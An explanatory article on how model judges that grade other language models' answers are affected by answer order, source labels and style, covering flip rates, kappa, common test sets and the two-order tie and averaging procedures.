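# Blinding Graders to Model Identity, Authorship and Answer Order

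## What blinding a grader means and how its effect is measured

Blinding a grader means hiding facts that shouldn't affect the grade, above all who wrote the answer. A *grader* is a person or a model that scores or compares answers. Journals blind referees when they remove authors' names from a manuscript before sending it out for review. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also need blinding because developers now use them to grade the output of other language models. A language model acting as a grader is called a *model judge*. The order of the answers shouldn't affect the grade either, but test designers can only vary it, not hide it, because a grader comparing two answers has to read one of them first.

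A grader might compare two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an openly released model. If the answers carry the models' names, GPT-3.5's comes first, and the grader prefers it, that single verdict doesn't show whether the cause was the content, the better-known name or the position. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave this pair to GPT-4 without the models' names and in both orders. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer it read first, although its instructions told it to disregard the order. Its explanations would each have seemed plausible alone, but they changed with the order. It praised one answer for covering dress code and language when that answer came first, and the other for covering forms of address and eye contact when the order was reversed.

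### Two formats and three routes

In *pairwise grading*, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. In *pointwise grading*, the grader scores one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 10. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, so 80 questions need 1,200 comparisons, or 2,400 if the grader sees every pair in both orders. Pointwise grading needs only 480 scores. Zheng and colleagues expect pointwise scores to miss small differences between two answers and to change more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Either format can include a reference solution for the grader.

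Irrelevant information reaches the grader in three ways: through the answer's position, a label naming its author, or a style that reveals the author.

*Position bias* is a systematic tendency to favor the answer in a given slot, whatever its content. It can occur only in pairwise grading and other formats that present several answers together, because pointwise grading has no slots to compare.

A *source label* is text that tells the grader, truly or falsely, who wrote an answer. Experimenters deliberately attach false labels to unchanged answers to isolate the label's effect. Grading with no source label is the *blind condition*. On Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that Zheng and colleagues describe, a visitor puts one question to two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns their names. Even a name like "Assistant A" might sway a judge, so Zheng and colleagues repeated their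 position test with the assistants renamed to separate a preference for the name from a preference for the position.

Style is harder to remove than a name, because a model's habits of phrasing and layout remain after its name is deleted. A model judge may therefore grade answers written in its own style. *Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. *Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. The main difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. An experiment could separate favouritism from quality by rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, but Zheng and colleagues point out that this is hard to do.

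### Evenness and accuracy

People often confuse a grader's evenness with its accuracy. Evenness means that its verdicts don't change when something irrelevant does, such as the order of the answers or their labels. Accuracy means that its verdicts match the *ground truth*, a label for the right answer that does not depend on the grader, such as a checked solution or a test result.

The usual measure of evenness across answer orders is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers trade places. Some papers report the complement, which Zheng and colleagues call consistency and Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, call the positional agreement rate. Position bias is a different quantity. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measure it by how far the first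 slot's share of wins departs from one half when the judge has seen every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge flips on 20 pairs in 100, choosing the first slot in both orders on ten of them and the second slot in both orders on the other ten. Its flip rate is 20%, but its position bias on this measure is zero because it favors each slot equally often.

Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a judge agrees with itself when it grades the same items again, not whether it is biased. Norman and colleagues warn that a judge that always picks the answer in the first slot will be perfectly consistent from run to run, yet as biased toward position as possible.

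Measuring flips requires *two-order grading*, which means grading each pair twice, once in each order, and combining the verdicts. One common way to combine them is the *tie rule*, which records a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. The rule guarantees that order cannot decide the recorded winner, but not that the verdicts it keeps are correct. Four invented judges illustrate this. Each grades 100 pairs in both orders, every pair holds one right and one wrong answer, and none of the judges calls ties.

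| Invented judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flips | Flip rate | Accuracy, averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 75% |
| Wavering | 70 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 75% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Always picks the first slot | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 50% |

The judge that picks the longer answer is perfectly even, but it is less accurate than the judge that always picks the first answer. Its score of 40 assumes that the longer answer is right in 40 of the 100 pairs, and length might be a good guide on other pairs. The steady and wavering judges are equally accurate, but only one of them is even.

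The table also shows the limit of what a correction for order can achieve. Let *c* be the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders, *w* the share it gets wrong in both, and *f* the share on which its verdict flips, so that *c* + *w* + *f* = 1. A flipping pair yields one right verdict and one wrong one, so accuracy averaged over the two orders is *c* + *f*/2. A correction that acts only on order can change only the flipping pairs. Accuracy would rise to *c* + *f* if it settled all of them correctly and fall to *c* if it settled all of them wrongly. The wavering judge could therefore reach 80% at best and 70% at worst. It gets the other 20 pairs wrong in both orders for some other reason, so shuffling the answers doesn't correct them.

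Likewise, removing a source label can change the verdict only on pairs where the label was deciding it, and the change may not be an improvement. If the more famous of two models is usually right, a grader who relies on the name will often be right too. Blinding that grader makes the verdicts fairer to the lesser-known model but less accurate overall. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

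Many grading errors have nothing to do with who wrote an answer or where it appears. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. One assistant correctly answered 19, the number of integers from −14 to 4, and the other gave a worked derivation ending in 20. GPT-4 was instructed to solve the problem independently before comparing the answers, but it repeated the faulty derivation, including the miscount, and chose 20. It had reached 19 when given the question alone. Zheng and colleagues do not report what GPT-4 did with the answers reversed. If it made the same miscount, its verdict would be the same in both orders but still wrong, and hiding the assistants' identities would not correct it.

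### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters a grader, because two graders who guess will agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two graders after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Ground-truth labels can take the place of the second grader.

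Suppose a judge grades 100 pairs, and the right answer is in slot A for 50 of them and in slot B for the other 50. The judge picks each slot 50 times and agrees with the labels on 80 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for A plus 0.5 × 0.5 for B, which is 0.5. So κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the judge's improvement over chance is 60% of the maximum possible.

With balanced two-way labels, *p*ₑ stays at 0.5 however much the judge favors one slot, so kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one and gives no information about position bias beyond what accuracy gives. Kappa measures correctness when the labels come from checked solutions, and agreement with human taste when they come from human votes.

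If ties are allowed, and both the labels and the judge's verdicts divide evenly among A, B and tie, chance agreement drops to one third, and the same 80 agreements in 100 give a kappa of 0.7. Many papers leave ties out of the raw agreement rate, so readers have to check that the agreement rate and kappa cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 on one test set, and attribute the gap to chance. With chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement on the same items would give a kappa near 0.78. Most of the gap they report probably comes from the ties, which their agreement rate excludes.

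### What the labels mean in four test sets

Research on these corrections often uses the same four collections of answer pairs. Accuracy on each collection means agreement with its labels, but the labels record different things in each.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-part questions, ranging from creative writing to mathematics. Its labels record which of two anonymous answers a human labeller preferred, with ties allowed. The 58 labellers were mostly graduate students. Two randomly chosen labellers agreed on a first-turn question 63% of the time when ties were counted and 81% when they were excluded. Because labellers disagree with each other, a judge that disagrees with a label may sometimes be right.

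LLMBar, from Zeng and colleagues, has 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often while looking better. For some pairs, they took a polished answer to a similar but different instruction and paired it with a plainer answer to the right one. They then had four judges built on ChatGPT grade the candidate pairs in both orders, discarded any pair that most of the eight verdicts got right, and checked the rest by hand. This procedure produced 319 of the pairs. The other 100 come from existing preference data, which they filtered and corrected until one answer in each pair was objectively better. Two expert annotators agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs. The labels identify the answer that follows the instruction, but that answer may not be true.

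*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to strict ground truth because it uses hard questions with checkable answers. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, producing 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge has few stylistic differences to go on and cannot favor its own answer over another model's. However, the pairs are hardest for GPT-4o because they come from questions it answers inconsistently.

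The sets also differ in how they score a judge that changes its preferred answer when the order is swapped. Zheng and colleagues apply the tie rule. Zeng and colleagues average accuracy over the two orders, so a pair with a changed verdict earns half a point. Tan and colleagues count such a pair as wrong, reasoning that the judge is guessing or cannot reliably tell the answers apart. The wavering judge in the table would score 75% under the averaging rule and 70% under the stricter one for the same verdicts. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the level of random guessing, which fits a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that guess in both orders. A judge that guessed separately for each order would be right both times on only a quarter of the pairs.

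*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, spanning chat, reasoning and safety. It was built to test reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, but researchers also use it to test model judges. The chosen answers are better in different ways. According to *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), people or a strong model such as GPT-4 judged which answer was better. Tan and colleagues describe parts of the set that are closer to ground truth, which pair correct mathematical proofs with incorrect ones and working code with buggy code. In the blog post announcing RewardBench, Pyatkin, Miranda and colleagues mention rejected answers that look good but answer the wrong prompt, much as in LLMBar. A single overall score on RewardBench combines all of these comparisons.

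The order of the answers in RewardBench can also mislead. Norman and colleagues found that the standard program for loading it into a pairwise test puts every chosen answer in slot A, so a judge that always picks A without reading would score 100%. A judge that reads carefully and gets 95 of 100 pairs right would have a kappa of 0. It picks A 95% of the time and every label is A, so chance agreement is 0.95, the same as its actual agreement. Norman and colleagues randomly shuffled the slots for each pair before grading.

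## How the order of answers changes verdicts

Researchers noticed that order mattered as soon as they began using language models as graders. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favored the first answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that, with ChatGPT as the judge, they could make Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by arranging the order of the answers. The favored position varied by judge. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4 tended to favor the first position and ChatGPT the second.

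Those judges are several generations old. Newer ones change their verdicts less often when the answers swap positions, but nearly all still do sometimes. Recent studies report different rates, even for the same judge, partly because they measure them differently.

### Three measures and why they disagree

The flip rate and position bias are both computed by grading each pair in both orders. Ignoring ties, let *F* be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot in both orders, and *S* the share on which it picks the second slot in both. The judge's preferred answer changes on these pairs, so the flip rate is *F* + *S*. The first slot's share of all verdicts is ½ + (*F* − *S*)/2, so position bias, the distance of that share from one half, is |*F* − *S*|/2. Position bias is therefore at most half the flip rate, and equals half only when every flip favors the same slot. For example,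 a judge with *F* = 0.18 and *S* = 0.02 has a flip rate of 0.20 and a position bias of 0.08.

The flip rate also counts noise. A judge whose verdicts vary from run to run will sometimes flip after a swap even if order has no effect on it. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, therefore first gave each judge the same prompts three times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. If that share is low, a flip is weak evidence that order affected the verdict.

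Shi and colleagues also showed that two older ways of measuring which slot a judge favors can rank the same judges differently. Suppose judge A flips on 2 pairs in 100, both times toward the first slot, and judge B flips on 40, with 30 toward the first slot and 10 toward the second. As a share of flipped pairs, A looks worse, because 100% of its flips favor the first slot, compared with 75% of B's. As a share of all pairs, B looks far worse. Shi and colleagues multiply the two figures and rescale the result to run from −1 (always the first slot) to 1 (always the second). On that scale A scores about −0.02 and B about −0.20, which is the sensible ranking.

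A third measure is the identical-answers test, which gives the judge the same text in both slots, so any preference must come from the slot. The test is easy to run and needs no labels. But a judge that may call ties can detect that the texts match and call a tie every time, which earns a perfect score without showing what the judge does when two answers differ slightly.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

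The largest recent measurement is by Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges made by nine providers. They ran the tests in March and April 2026 with temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to zero. They measured position bias on MT-Bench, where the judge may call a tie, and flip rates on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench for 17 of the judges. The table shows eight of those 17.

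| Judge | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) | Test-retest reliability (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.932 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.959 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.164 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.977 |
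| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.888 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.958 |

Across the 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The median flip rate was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench. Small and cheap models tended to show the most bias, but price and provider don't reliably predict how biased a particular judge will be. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the second-highest bias in the study.

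Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most biased of the 17 judges but also the two most repeatable, so a team that chose a judge by repeatability alone would have favored them.

MiniMax M2.7 has nearly the same flip rate on MT-Bench as Qwen 3 8B, but its position bias is small and its test-retest reliability is the lowest of the 17 models. Its other consistency figures imply that roughly 11 in 100 verdicts would change between two runs even if the answers weren't swapped, so more than half of its flips may be random variation. Averaging over repeated runs would make MiniMax M2.7's verdicts more stable but wouldn't help Qwen 3 8B, which gives the same biased answer each time.

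By the arithmetic above, no position-bias figure should exceed half the flip rate on the same pairs, but nine of the 17 judges' figures do, and Qwen 3 8B's almost equals its flip rate. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts are too consistent between runs for noise to explain a twofold gap. Norman and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how ties count. If ties stay in the total, a judge that ties on 10% of verdicts and splits the rest evenly between the slots gets a bias of 0.05 without preferring either. The figures may instead be the difference between the two slots' shares, which would double the scale. In either case, the column is more reliable for showing that Qwen 3 8B has a stronger bias than Claude Opus 4.6 than for measuring the exact size of either bias. The flip rates don't have this problem. The position-bias figures are also unsigned, so they don't show which slot a judge prefers.

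Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted built-in reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer. They had written down a prediction that three models built for such reasoning, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would show a bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran with reasoning off, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up to 128 tokens for it (a token is a word or part of one). The 0.083 for GPT-5.4 was therefore measured with reasoning off, and the figure may differ when the model judges with reasoning on.

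It is unsettled whether reasoning makes judges less sensitive to answer order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised the reasoning setting of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high and found that its verdicts became more consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found partly conflicting evidence. It compared the scores judges gave in the two orders, with and without written reasoning first. Leaving out the reasoning always lowered the mean squared difference between the two orders, even where it raised the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives the most weight to the largest gaps, so judges that skipped the reasoning made fewer extreme swings, though their scores sometimes differed more on average.

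### The same judge in different studies

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a position bias of 0.125 in Norman and colleagues' table but almost none in Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues. Both results can be true because the tests differed. Norman and colleagues gave the model 2,391 comparisons between answers that really differed, and it changed its verdict on 12% of them when the order changed. Soumik used 50 pairs of identical answers, and no judge scored above 0.04. His judges could call a tie, which was the right verdict on every pair, so they only had to notice that the two texts matched. A score of 0.04 on 50 pairs is also a net difference of two verdicts, too few to tell a small bias from none. The test therefore doesn't support Soumik's conclusion that position bias is now negligible in all five judges he tested.

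Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias was 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test, close to the middle of the 21. But when Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, gave it pairs of summaries of the same news article, written by different summarizing systems, it overwhelmingly preferred whichever summary came second.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders 87% of the time. That is 794 of the 908 pairs on which its verdict changed with the order, ties set aside, so the percentage measures the direction of the flips, not how often the judge flipped. The table doesn't give the total number of pairs, but the main experiments used 1,000. If the table covers the same 1,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times on 79% of all pairs, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 27%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on only 142 pairs,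 and those flips were spread more evenly between the two slots. Although the total is uncertain, 908 flips suggests a much higher rate than on MT-Bench, where the same Claude model flipped on 12% of pairs.

Two differences between the tests might explain this, though nobody has varied them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues told the judge to output only a single letter, while Norman and colleagues' judges wrote some reasoning along with the verdict. The material also differed. Summaries of the same article probably resemble each other more than two chatbots' answers to an open question do, so a judge has fewer differences on which to base a verdict.

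The same model can even favor different slots on different material. GPT-4o-mini favored the second slot on these summaries, by 273 flipped pairs to 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first, choosing the first-shown answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. Shi and colleagues saw the same instability on a larger scale, with a single judge's preferred slot changing from task to task. Subtracting a fixed amount from one slot's score, based on a test on other material, could therefore make a judge more biased.

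An average over many questions can also hide the lean, because leans in opposite directions cancel out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, chose the first-shown answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is well within chance. But 24 of the 29 questions, taken individually, showed a statistically significant lean toward one slot for both judges.

### Close pairs and hard pairs

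Zhang and colleagues give a simple model of order effects that may explain many of these differences. In it, θ is how much better the judge finds answer A than answer B, and β is the judge's bias toward the first slot. When A comes first, the log odds that the judge picks A over B are 2θ + 2β. When A comes second, they are 2θ − 2β. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β, and adding them and dividing by four gives θ. If A is only shown first, only the sum of θ and β can be estimated, so the judge's preference for A can't be separated from its bias toward the first slot.

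On the summaries, Zhang and colleagues estimate β at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative number means a pull toward the second slot. If the judge considers two summaries equally good, a β of −2.35 makes the odds about 110 to 1 in favor of the second, and −0.57 makes them about 3 to 1. In this model, order decides the verdict only where β is larger in magnitude than θ. A judge with a modest pull will therefore flip on close pairs but not on clear ones, so its flip rate will depend on how many close pairs the test contains.

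The model assumes that the pull is equally strong on every pair, which needs checking against data. Shi and colleagues appear to test this directly. They ran 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks, and related each judge's consistency to the quality gap between the two models' answers. Judges were more consistent when the gap was larger, and the length of the texts mattered very little.

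But part of that link comes from the way they calculate the gap. They have no outside measure of quality, so they use the judge's own verdicts. A model's win rate is the share of pairs it wins in both orders, plus half of the ties and half of the pairs on which the verdict flipped. The quality gap is how far that win rate is from one half. Suppose a judge flips on 60 pairs in 100. Even if one model wins all of the other 40, its win rate is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 and the gap is 0.20. If the judge never flips, the gap can reach 0.50. A judge that flips a lot can't produce a large gap, whatever the true quality of the answers, so some of the correlation would appear even if order had nothing to do with closeness. They also found that judges were more prone to position bias on pairs where many judges disagreed with one another, and this result depends less on the formula.

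Feng and colleagues ran a better test, because they controlled how close in quality the answers were before any judge saw them. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions, making 15 pairs per question. In the easy set, the six answers came from six models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores from a separate model confirmed that the hard-set answers were closer in quality, and people took 10.4 minutes to compare a hard pair and 7.3 minutes to compare an easy one.

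All 13 judges flipped more often on the hard set. The flip rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, rose from 0.072 to 0.250, and that of GPT-5-Chat rose from 0.143 to 0.436. When the results are split by five kinds of question, the flip rate rose in 64 of the 65 combinations of judge and kind of question. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku on mathematics, where it fell from 0.367 to 0.292. The result doesn't seem to depend on Gemini's style of writing. Feng and colleagues built a second hard set from a Qwen model's answers, and the one judge they tested on it, Qwen3-4B, had almost the same flip rate as on the first (0.386 against 0.388).

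These judges ran at their default temperature, so some of the extra flips are probably noise, which also grows when two answers are hard to tell apart. Feng and colleagues repeated the test ten times for two judges and found that the overall rate barely moved. The rate is therefore reproducible, but individual verdicts could still change from run to run. Norman and colleagues' figures help separate noise from the effect of order because they come from temperature zero. Between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, their judges' average test-retest reliability fell only from 0.943 to 0.911 while the median flip rate nearly doubled, so most of that increase must come from order.

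JudgeBench pairs are close in that GPT-4o wrote both answers, and many judges find them hard. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 0.077 on MT-Bench to 0.253 on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.127 to 0.380. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 0.02. These two also agreed with JudgeBench's correct answers far more than the other judges did, with kappas of 0.875 and 0.841. A pair isn't close for a judge that can see which of two similar solutions contains the error. Order therefore affects the verdict when the judge can't tell the answers apart, and a more capable judge will have fewer such pairs on the same test.

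*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of judgments. Stronger judges showed less position bias but still showed some. Of the upgrades from one version to the next, only Qwen3's step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters gave a robust gain, and no MiniMax release clearly improved on the one before it.

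Closeness explains much of the variation between tests, including the near-zero result on duplicates that allow a tie, the low flip rates on easy pairs and the high ones on hard pairs. It only partly explains Claude Haiku 4.5's results. To overcome a pull of −2.35, the judge would have to find the first summary better at odds of more than 110 to 1, and the same model showed no pull of that size on MT-Bench. Something in the prompt or the material must have changed β itself.

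### Longer lists and rubrics

Order matters more when the judge sees more than two answers at once. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asking the judge to rank a whole list directly produced the most position bias of the methods compared, and a method with an intermediate step produced the least. Balancing the order is also harder with more answers. Shi and colleagues gave judges lists of three and placed each answer in each position once, which uses three of the six possible orders. This balances the positions but not the sequence, because for any two answers, one comes before the other in two of the three orders. Pointwise grading shows the judge one answer at a time, but a rubric still lists its criteria or score levels in some order. The effect of that order can be tested in a similar way, by shuffling the items, grading the answer again, and counting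 how many scores change.

### Human graders

People also give different verdicts when the answers trade places, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to order. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers to 50 of their questions. The verdicts for the two orders conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. The second figure is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25%, and Feng and colleagues take it as a sign that human labels are a fragile standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could repeat a remembered verdict. Two people often disagree about a pair even when they see it in the same order, as the MT-Bench labellers did, so these conflicts could have arisen with no order effect at all.

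The imbalance is smaller in preference data collected for training language models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, one slot's share of the verdicts is 5.1 points higher than the other's. Labellers may lean toward that slot, or the better answers may have landed there more often. Only showing the same pairs in both orders could separate these explanations. *PARIKSHA*, an evaluation of language models in Indian languages, includes such a check and reports over 90% consistency when the answers are flipped. The remaining inconsistency is an upper limit on the effect of order, since people also change their minds for other reasons.

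Order can affect human graders even when they score one piece of work at a time, because things such as fatigue or a shifting standard carry over from one piece to the next. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias and System-Induced Surname Initial Disparity*, Pei, Wang and Li (2024) found that work graded later tended to get lower marks in Canvas, software that universities use to collect and grade assignments. Canvas lists students alphabetically by default, so students with surnames late in the alphabet tended to get lower marks. A model judge avoids this problem if it receives each answer in a separate call, because it has no earlier answers to compare it with. The problem can return if a single prompt asks the model to score a whole batch of answers.

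## Swapping answer positions and combining the two verdicts

The designer of a pairwise test can call the judge once with the answers in random order, call it in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree, or call it in both orders and average its scores or probabilities. All three procedures prevent a general bias toward one position from favoring one model over a whole test. They affect accuracy differently, and much of the difference comes from how the test scores ties.

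### How each procedure works

Suppose a judge compares answers from models X and Y. With random order, a program tosses a coin for each question to decide which model's answer goes in slot A, calls the judge once, and maps the chosen slot back to its model. A judge that leans toward slot A then helps X on about half of the questions and Y on the other half, but the lean still decides individual verdicts. A judge that always picks slot A would give both models a win rate near 50%, however much they differ in quality.

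Two-order grading with the tie rule calls the judge a second time with the answers reversed. This is a separate call, so the judge can't see its earlier verdict. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the result is a tie, but programs differ when one verdict is a tie and the other names a winner. Soumik records a tie in that case, while one of the methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* keeps the verdict that names a winner.

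Averaging also takes two calls, but it uses the strength of the judge's preference. In the version based on scores, the judge scores both answers in each call. Suppose X gets 8 and Y gets 7 when X comes first, and X gets 6 and Y gets 9 when Y comes first. The averages are 7 for X and 8 for Y, so Y wins. The tie rule would have recorded a tie because the two calls favored different answers.

The other version averages the judge's probabilities over the two orders. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might output next, so if the judge must answer with a slot letter, the probabilities of the letters measure how strongly it prefers one slot. Suppose it chooses X with probability 0.95 when X comes first and 0.30 when X comes second. The average is 0.625, so X wins. This version needs access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

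### The model behind averaging

Averaging the log odds from the two orders relies on the model that Zhang and colleagues used to estimate order effects on news summaries, with *m* in place of 2θ and *b* in place of 2β. The log odds of choosing X are *m* + *b* when X comes first and *m* − *b* when it comes second, so the position effect *b* cancels and their mean is *m*.

In the example above, the probabilities 0.95 and 0.30 correspond to log odds of 2.94 and −0.85. Their mean gives *m* = 1.05, and half their difference gives *b* = 1.90. Without an order effect, the judge would choose X with probability 0.74, whereas averaging the two probabilities directly gives 0.625. The two averages can give different levels of confidence, but with two options and no ties the winner is always the same. Two probabilities average above one half exactly when the first exceeds one minus the second, which is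 also exactly when their log odds sum to more than zero.

The pull *b* can vary between pairs without harm, as long as it is the same in both calls on a given pair. The method fails when the pull depends on which answer comes first. If X gains *b*₁ from being first and Y gains *b*₂, the log odds of choosing X in the two calls are *m* + *b*₁ and *m* − *b*₂, and their mean is *m* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/2. Suppose the judge slightly prefers Y, with *m* = −0.2, but X gains 2 from being first and Y gains only 1. The mean is then 0.3, and X wins. This could happen if a long, confident answer set the standard for the next answer and a short one didn't. The two calls can't reveal the problem because they provide only two numbers, and there are three unknowns, *m*, *b*₁ and *b*₂.

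### The effect on accuracy

The arithmetic in this subsection is derived from the definitions and is not a published result. It assumes that every pair has one right answer and that the judge always names a winner. Let *c* be the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders and *q* the share on which it flips, written *f* in the earlier accuracy formula.

One call in random order is right on half of the flipping pairs, so its expected accuracy is *c* + *q*/2. The tie rule gives no winner on these pairs, so its accuracy is *c* if a tie counts as wrong and *c* + *q*/2 if a tie earns half a point.

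Averaging the two scores produces a winner on almost every flipping pair. Let *r* be the share of these pairs on which the averaged score favors the right answer. Accuracy is then *c* + *qr*, which differs from a single call's accuracy by *q*(*r* − ½), so averaging helps only if *r* is more than ½.

For example, suppose a judge grades 100 pairs in both orders. It gets 64 right both times and 16 wrong both times, and its verdict on the other 20 changes with the order. If *r* is 0.7, averaging settles 14 of those 20 correctly.

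| Procedure | Calls | Right on the 20 flipping pairs | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, random order | 100 | 10 (expected) | 74 |
| Tie rule, tie counts as wrong | 200 | 0 | 64 |
| Tie rule, tie earns half a point | 200 | 10 (as half points) | 74 |
| Averaging | 200 | 14 | 78 |

The judge picks the same winners on the 80 steady pairs in every row. The first three rows also show the same behavior on the flipping pairs and differ only in scoring. The drop from 74 to 64 happens because the tie rule no longer counts ten correct verdicts that depended on a coin toss, not because the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

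A fifth option is to treat a tie as no verdict. The judge is then right on 64 of the 80 pairs it decides, or 80%, and the other 20 can go to a person or a stronger model. If that second grader were right on 18 of the 20, 82 of the 100 final verdicts would be correct. This is the best use of the tie rule when accuracy matters, because the judge is least reliable on the pairs where its verdict changes with the order.

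The value of *r* depends on why the judge flips. In the log-odds model, it flips only when *b* is larger in magnitude than *m*, so its preference is weak on the pairs where it flips. Its weak preferences are probably right less often than its firm ones. A judge that is right on 80% of its steady pairs, like the one in the example, might have an *r* between 0.5 and 0.8, but it could also be below 0.5.

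No averaging method can raise accuracy by more than *q*/2, where *q* is the share of pairs on which the grader's verdict flips when the answers are swapped. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on about 2% of JudgeBench pairs, so averaging could add at most about one percentage point there. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38%, so averaging could add up to 19 points.

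### A test of the tie rule on two kinds of data

Soumik tested the tie rule on five judges between April and June 2025. He drew 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, and 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The baseline was a single call with a short prompt. Judges could call a tie in either condition, and a verdict, including a tie, counted as correct only if it matched the label.

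| Judge | MT-Bench, one call | MT-Bench, tie rule | Change | LLMBar, one call | LLMBar, tie rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | +0.7 | 83.5% | 76.0% | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | +0.8 | 74.0% | 70.0% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | +1.5 | 73.4% | 62.3% | −11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | +3.0 | 66.5% | 60.0% | −6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | +4.7 | 80.0% | 78.5% | −1.5 |

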